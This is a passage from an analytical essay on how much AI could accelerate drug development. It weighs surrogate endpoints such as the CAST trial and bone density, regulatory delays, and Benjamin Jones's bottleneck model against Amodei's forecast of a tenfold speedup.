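Doctors have sometimes trusted a surrogate with fatal results. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Researchers chose patients whose extra beats had already responded to encainide or flecainide and randomly assigned them to continue the drug or take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

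The drugs succeeded on the surrogate endpoint, suppressing the extra beats. Those beats did predict death, but suppressing them with these drugs didn't prevent it, and the drugs had other effects on damaged hearts. CAST also shows that Amodei's statistical point applies to harm. The researchers needed only ten months and about 1,500 patients to detect the harm because the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

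Bone density has much better support than the extra heartbeats had, because SABRE checked it against fractures in 50 trials. The Institute for Progress also argues that fluoride was an exception. Nearly all other osteoporosis drugs work through the cells that break down or build bone, and today's animal tests would reveal a drug that made bone brittle. FDA guidance recommends testing bone quality in rats whose ovaries have been removed and in a larger animal, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

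This reassurance is weakest for the drugs that a superhuman intelligence is supposed to invent. SABRE's trials show that bone density predicts fractures for familiar kinds of drug. A drug that works in a new way might raise bone density without preventing fractures, as fluoride did, so researchers would have less reason to trust bone density as a surrogate.

Amodei hopes that AI will develop new surrogates, especially for ageing and diseases in which brain cells die. AI might find promising candidates quickly in existing scans and blood tests. To check a candidate as SABRE did, researchers would need many finished trials that recorded both the early sign and the eventual outcome, including some trials of drugs that worked. Nobody has such a collection for ageing. The Institute for Progress expects that validating a new surrogate could take several decades under the present system.

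### Which delays intelligence could shorten

Biology determines how long a trial must wait for bones to break or a late harm to appear. More effective drugs and reliable surrogate endpoints can shorten the wait for evidence of benefit, and a superhuman intelligence could plausibly help with both. It would help less with unexpected harms, unless it could predict them well enough that regulators no longer required safety data from long trials.

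Recruiting patients, signing contracts with hospitals and shipping samples are logistical problems. Teslo expects AI to help a little with these by choosing hospitals, matching patients to trials and drafting documents. Amodei's list includes a more ambitious idea, the synthetic control arm, in which researchers compare treated patients with records of similar past patients and so recruit fewer people for a comparison group. But the two groups may differ in ways the records don't show. A small difference in how often women fall could hide or imitate a modest reduction in fractures. That difference would matter less if the drug prevented nearly all fractures, but a trial of such a drug needs relatively few patients anyway.

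AI may help most before a trial begins. Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI*, a deliberately one-sided essay, estimates that changing a trial's plan costs $150,000 to $300,000 and takes at least three to six months. The company has to revise its statistical plan, notify regulators, obtain new ethics approvals and retrain staff at every hospital. An AI that found a better dose halfway through might therefore make the trial longer, but finding that dose before the start would avoid these changes.

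Other delays come from law and official procedure, and governments can remove some of these without AI. In Australia, a company that wants to start an early trial usually needs approval only from an ethics committee, which also reviews the science. The company then notifies the national regulator, which can still inspect or stop the trial. In the United States, both an ethics board and the FDA review the plan. Teslo reports that Australian sites can start giving patients the drug about twice as fast, though her evidence is informal interviews with industry leaders. The FDA normally has only 30 days to object to a first human trial, so companies in Australia probably save much of this time by having less to prepare.

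Australia also lets researchers make treatments for small trials under more flexible manufacturing rules. American researchers often have to meet the standards for mass-produced medicines, which Teslo says can cost millions of dollars for a study of a few patients. Looser rules for such studies would help most with treatments like CAR-T, whose developers learned what was wrong from very small trials.

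The FDA has become more flexible in some areas. In July 2025 it let Entera Bio plan a Phase III trial of an osteoporosis tablet around bone density, five months before it accepted the measure for everyone. It also made a plan that year to phase out some animal tests. Amodei wants regulators to go further and decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI simulations in place of particular tests. Otherwise, he argues, companies will have to keep running tests for years after they stop being necessary. SABRE's experience gives this worry some support, since the FDA took seven years to rule on a measurement that doctors already used every day.

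## How much faster drug discovery could become overall

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to reach the market, with five years of discovery, six of trials and one of regulatory review. These figures are invented but fairly close to the real averages. If an AI made discovery instant, the drug would still take seven years, which is 1.7 times as fast (12 ÷ 7). If trials also took half as long, the drug would take four years, which is three times as fast.

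Halving trial time saves three years in either case, but the proportional speedup is larger once discovery is instant. On its own, it cuts the total from 12 years to nine, making the path a third faster. After instant discovery, it cuts the total from seven years to four, making the path three-quarters faster.

These gains shorten the time each drug takes, but they don't automatically bring more drugs per year. If companies start ten successful programmes every year, ten drugs will come out every year, whether each takes 12 years or four. Approvals would rise temporarily while the last slow programmes and the first fast ones finished together, then fall back to ten a year unless companies used the time they saved to start more programmes.

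Choosing better drugs to test would produce more successful drugs without shortening any trial. If the success rate in trials rose from 10% to 50%, the same number of programmes would yield five times as many drugs.

A higher success rate helps less if patients are scarce, because most failures come before the largest trials, and a drug that doesn't fail uses more patients in later trials. With Sertkaya and colleagues' average trial sizes and success rates, and one trial per phase, a hundred drugs entering Phase I use about 33,000 patients and yield 12 or 13 medicines, or roughly 2,600 patients for each. If 80% of drugs passed each phase and regulators approved nearly all those that passed all three, the hundred would use about 64,000 patients and yield about 50 medicines, or 1,300 patients for each. With a fixed supply of patients, companies would get twice as many medicines, although the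 success rate had quadrupled.

The 12 years also cover only the time up to approval. In *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines*, an episode of their podcast Hard Drugs, Trefethen and Dattani follow medicines through manufacturing and delivery, and look for where biology, data and economics limit what AI can do. If a drug took another three years to reach most of the people who need it, with or without AI, the total would fall from 15 years to seven, and the threefold gain would shrink to about twofold. Amodei worries less about this stage because he thinks medicines, unlike many other technologies, generally get used once they are developed. Osteoporosis drugs are an exception, as most patients go untreated even after a fracture.

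### A model of bottlenecks in research

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, extends this kind of arithmetic to research in general. He treats research as a set of tasks. People do some, and machines, including microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, do the rest. The effect of AI on progress then depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them for its cost, and how much a weak task holds back the others. He represents the last of these by the number theta (θ).

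Theta determines how the results of separate tasks combine. If *n* equally important tasks have outputs *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>*n*</sub>, the rate of progress is proportional to:

[(*r*<sub>1</sub><sup>θ</sup> + … + *r*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>θ</sup>) ÷ *n*]<sup>1/θ</sup>

When θ is 1, this is the ordinary average, and excellent work on one task makes up for poor work on another. When θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which gives much more weight to the weakest tasks. Suppose two tasks each have an output of 1, and a machine raises one of them to 100. The ordinary average rises to 50.5, but the harmonic mean rises only to 1.98, and it would stay below 2 however much the machine improved that task.

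The 12-year programme also follows the harmonic rule, because its steps happen one after another and its total length is the sum of theirs. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law, which gives how much faster a whole program runs when only part of it gets faster.

Jones adds a fixed research budget, which researchers can move between tasks. Let *s* be the share of the budget that goes on machines. If machines became unlimitedly productive at the tasks they already do, the rate of progress would rise by a factor of:

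1 ÷ (1 − *s*)<sup>1 − 1/θ</sup>

Pay makes up about two-thirds of research spending in official statistics, so he usually sets *s* at one-third. With θ at −1, the exponent is 2 and the gain is 1 ÷ (2/3)², or 2.25. Research becomes 1.5 times as fast because the machine tasks no longer lower the average, and 1.5 times as fast again because the money once spent on them can go to the human tasks.

Even a limit of 2.25 may be too high, because the third of the budget that isn't spent on pay includes buildings, materials and instruments that no AI can replace. If AI could improve only half of what that money pays for, the limit would be 1.44.

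AI could do much more by taking over tasks from people. The table shows the gain when θ is −1. The figures of 2.25, 4 and 225 are Jones's own, and the others follow from his formulas if machines do half of all research tasks today, as he assumes in his examples.

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Gain if machines become 100 times as productive | Gain if machines become unlimitedly productive |
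|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 6.8 | 9 |
| 75% | 20 | 36 |
| 90% | 59 | 225 |

Making AI better matters little until it does most of the work. If AI takes over a quarter of human tasks, going from a hundredfold improvement to an unlimited one raises the gain only from 3.4 to 4.

The results also depend heavily on θ. If θ were −½, the limits of 2.25, 4 and 225 would rise to about 3.4, 8 and 3,375. If a project could move only as fast as its slowest task, the limits would fall to 1.5, 2 and 15.

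All these figures describe the initial jump in progress per dollar. The gain would shrink later if each advance made the next one harder. Jones thinks this has been true of economic growth and computer chips, and Eroom's law suggests it may be true of drugs.

### Evidence that bottlenecks are strong

Jones's most direct evidence for setting θ at −1 is a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It was below 0 in every field and about −1 in the typical one. But the study compared teams made up of different people, so its estimate shows how researchers' contributions combine. The contributions of an AI and a laboratory may combine differently.

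Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, also suggests a simpler test, which is to ask whether progress exploded when a machine became vastly better than people at one important task. He gives several cases where it didn't. Over five decades, the amount of computing a dollar buys grew by a factor of about 10<sup>17</sup>, while the productivity of the whole economy roughly tripled. Statistical software does in seconds a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economists don't seem to understand the economy ten times as fast as they used to, though he admits that this is hard to measure.

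We would also expect Eroom's law if θ were low and the weak task were predicting what a molecule does in patients. But costs rose for other reasons too, so we can't infer θ from the history of drug research.

Jones thinks superintelligence may speed up progress only modestly in fields such as drug development, where experiments are a large share of the tasks. It could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software, where nearly all the work is thinking. In his talk, he expected AlphaFold to help with cancer drugs but not to make their discovery ten times as fast, because so many of the later steps are experimental.

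These are judgements, since he hasn't estimated what share of drug development tasks AI could do. The model may also be too optimistic for drugs because it assumes that doubling the money spent on a task doubles its output, whereas spending more doesn't make late side effects appear sooner.

### Whether the list of tasks is fixed

In all of these calculations, AI does the existing tasks better or takes them over from people, but every task remains necessary. The argument from new methods is that a very intelligent AI would change which tasks are necessary. I think the two sides disagree mainly about this.

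In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) deliberately set aside the possibility that AI would find methods no current scientist would think of. They divided a research project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the results, and searched for evidence of how much AI speeds up each one. They concluded that present systems could make research about twice as fast. Future ones might do laboratory work up to 25 times as fast and mental work up to 100 times as fast. They left out replacing biological experiments with simulations because it is so hard to predict.

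The evidence behind the higher figures is uneven. One AI system took eight minutes to write encyclopaedia-style articles that take human editors 10 to 40 hours. But a robot took 72 hours instead of 120 to make a set of 20 chemical compounds. In a project to improve proteins, AI and robots took six months to do work that usually takes six to 12, partly because of shipping delays. The researchers thought the work could take one or two weeks if everything ran continuously.

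A small amount of unavoidable waiting would also undo most of the gain. Suppose a project's time is split equally between laboratory work and mental work. If the laboratory work became 25 times as fast and the mental work 100 times as fast, the whole project would be 40 times as fast. If a tenth of the original time were waiting that nobody could shorten, and the rest were split equally, the project would be only about eight times as fast.

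Hebenstreit and colleagues also interviewed eight senior biomedical researchers, who doubted that AI would greatly speed up designing and running experiments. They found a large speedup more plausible for writing and publishing papers. All eight expected the scientific community's slow adoption of new tools to be a serious bottleneck, and that would apply to methods invented by an AI too.

A new method could also shorten the trials themselves. Suppose the six years of trials in the 12-year programme with instant discovery consist of one year in Phase I, two in Phase II and three in Phase III. If grown tissue predicted patients' responses well enough to replace Phase II, the total would fall from seven years to five, and the overall gain would rise from 1.7-fold to 2.4-fold. If a surrogate endpoint also cut Phase III to one year, the drug would take three years, a fourfold gain and far more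 than an AI could achieve by only speeding up the paperwork for the same trials.

Jones's formula can account for such a change, because removing a task has the same effect as doing it perfectly at no cost. If AI does a quarter of human tasks with unlimited productivity, the tasks left to people used to take half of the budget, and the gain is 1 ÷ (½)², or 4. If a new method made half of those remaining tasks unnecessary, the gain would be 1 ÷ (¼)², or 16.

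The disagreement is mostly about Jones's assumption that the share of tasks AI does is an input to the model, not about the mathematics. If a more intelligent AI can also make tasks unnecessary, that share depends partly on intelligence, and the limit of 4 applies only to an AI that can't make tasks unnecessary.

This also makes the limit hard to measure in advance. Jones suggests listing the tasks in a field and comparing AI with people on each one. As a model for this, he cites PaperBench, which divides the work of reproducing 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 parts. The best AI in its 2025 results completed 21% of the work. But a list like this records how people did the research. Someone with a better method might have skipped much of that work, and the score wouldn't show it.

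However, new methods also create work, as Bronwyn Hall (2025) points out in a published comment on the model. Jones accepts that this could limit the share of tasks that machines do. One of Hall's examples is particle physics, where computers took over enormous calculations but people still do a large share of the important tasks. Cheap DNA sequencing likewise left biologists to find out what the DNA does. If grown bone replaced the rat test for osteoporosis drugs, people would have to grow the bone, keep it consistent between laboratories and compare its results with those in patients.

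In the same example, if the method that raised the gain from 4 to 16 also created new human work costing 5% of the original budget, the gain would be about 11. That is still far above 4, so the objection weakens the argument from new methods but doesn't refute it. An AI might also learn to do some of the new work.

Economists disagree about how such changes add up across a whole economy. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes several newer models of growth. In one, by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but the tasks that improve slowly still hold growth back. In another from the same year, growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. Neither model gives a figure for drug discovery.

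### Fifty to a hundred years of progress in five to ten

Amodei starts from bottlenecks too. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- The outside world has its own speed, which sets the pace of experiments.
- Data may be missing. He thinks biologists lack clear data more than they lack data, because thousands of other processes obscure the effect they want to measure.
- Some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead than people can now.
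- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and the need not to harm anyone.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects intelligence to overcome all of these limits over time, except the physical laws. An AI might develop new instruments and cell tests, and help set up places where trials involve less bureaucracy. In Jones's terms, Amodei expects the list of tasks to change, but only gradually.

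His forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten is a tenfold acceleration. It comes from his guess that powerful AI would make major discoveries at least ten times as often. The history of CRISPR only partly supports his reasons for that guess. He is open to a hundredfold acceleration over five to ten years, which would bring 1,000 years of progress, but he is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one. That would require nearly every animal experiment and new instrument to work the first time.

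Jones applies his model to powerful AI and finds that, with θ at −1, a tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over roughly half of the tasks that human researchers do now, however intelligent it is. He concludes that if more than half of those tasks can't be done on a computer, even millions of cheap AI geniuses won't produce that acceleration. Amodei's virtual biologist can also direct laboratory robots and people. The robots would raise the share of tasks that machines do, but tasks that technicians carry out on an AI's instructions would still count as human tasks.

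For medicines, the forecast also depends on Amodei's estimate that a very good drug could get through testing in about a year. He says the plan needs "a few tries". Five to ten years leaves time for several tries if each takes one year, but only one or two if each takes four, as in the threefold example. If an AI invents a method near the end of that period, the first drugs from it would come after the period is over.

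A tenfold rise in drugs per year would mean about 380 FDA approvals annually instead of 38. If half of all drugs that entered trials succeeded, each approved drug would require half as many trial patients as now, but companies would still need about five times as many patients in total. Trials of drugs with much larger effects would need fewer patients, so Amodei's forecast is more plausible if AI makes drugs much more effective as well as more numerous.

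Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and he thinks AI could reduce both cases and deaths by 95% or more. At 2% a year, death rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% fall would take nearly 150 years. His prediction for cancer therefore goes further than speeding up the present trend tenfold for a decade, which would produce the 87% fall. Some of that trend also comes from people smoking less, which is unrelated to laboratory methods.

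The acceleration would probably differ a lot between diseases. Transformer points out that biologists can trace cystic fibrosis and sickle cell anaemia to a single faulty molecule, but not cancer, heart disease or Alzheimer's. Much of the data they need about those three diseases doesn't exist yet, and some of it will accumulate only as fast as people age. Amodei is still optimistic about Alzheimer's. He thinks biologists mainly lack tools to separate its causes, and that a simple treatment might prevent it once they understand them. Even if he is right about the tools, researchers testing a preventive treatment would have to wait to see who becomes ill, unless they first find a reliable surrogate endpoint.

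### If AI goes far beyond genius level

Some readers of the essay think the forecast is too cautious. They object that Amodei imagines AI staying slightly smarter than the best human scientists for five to ten years, only faster and more numerous, when such a system could help build a far more intelligent one. He does expect that to happen, but he thinks it will matter less than people imagine because the other limits will then hold back progress. He also says the pace he describes is probably close to the most society can absorb without extreme turbulence, so his forecast isn't purely an estimate of what is technically possible.

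His critics answer that nobody can be confident these limits are unavoidable, because such an AI could give each one far more thought than humanity has ever given to any subject. They suggest it might build microscopic machines, or robots that run experiments much faster than people can.

If the list of tasks stayed fixed, the table would support Amodei's view. With a quarter of human tasks taken over, even unlimited productivity raises the gain only to 4. With 90% taken over, going from a hundredfold improvement in productivity to an unlimited one raises the gain from 59 to 225. A far more intelligent AI would therefore make a large difference mainly if machines already did nearly everything, or if it could remove tasks that a merely brilliant AI would have to leave in place.

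Some tasks look easier to remove than others. A cell test might replace an animal test within a few years, but it is much harder to see how an AI could remove the year doctors spend watching for harm from a new kind of drug.
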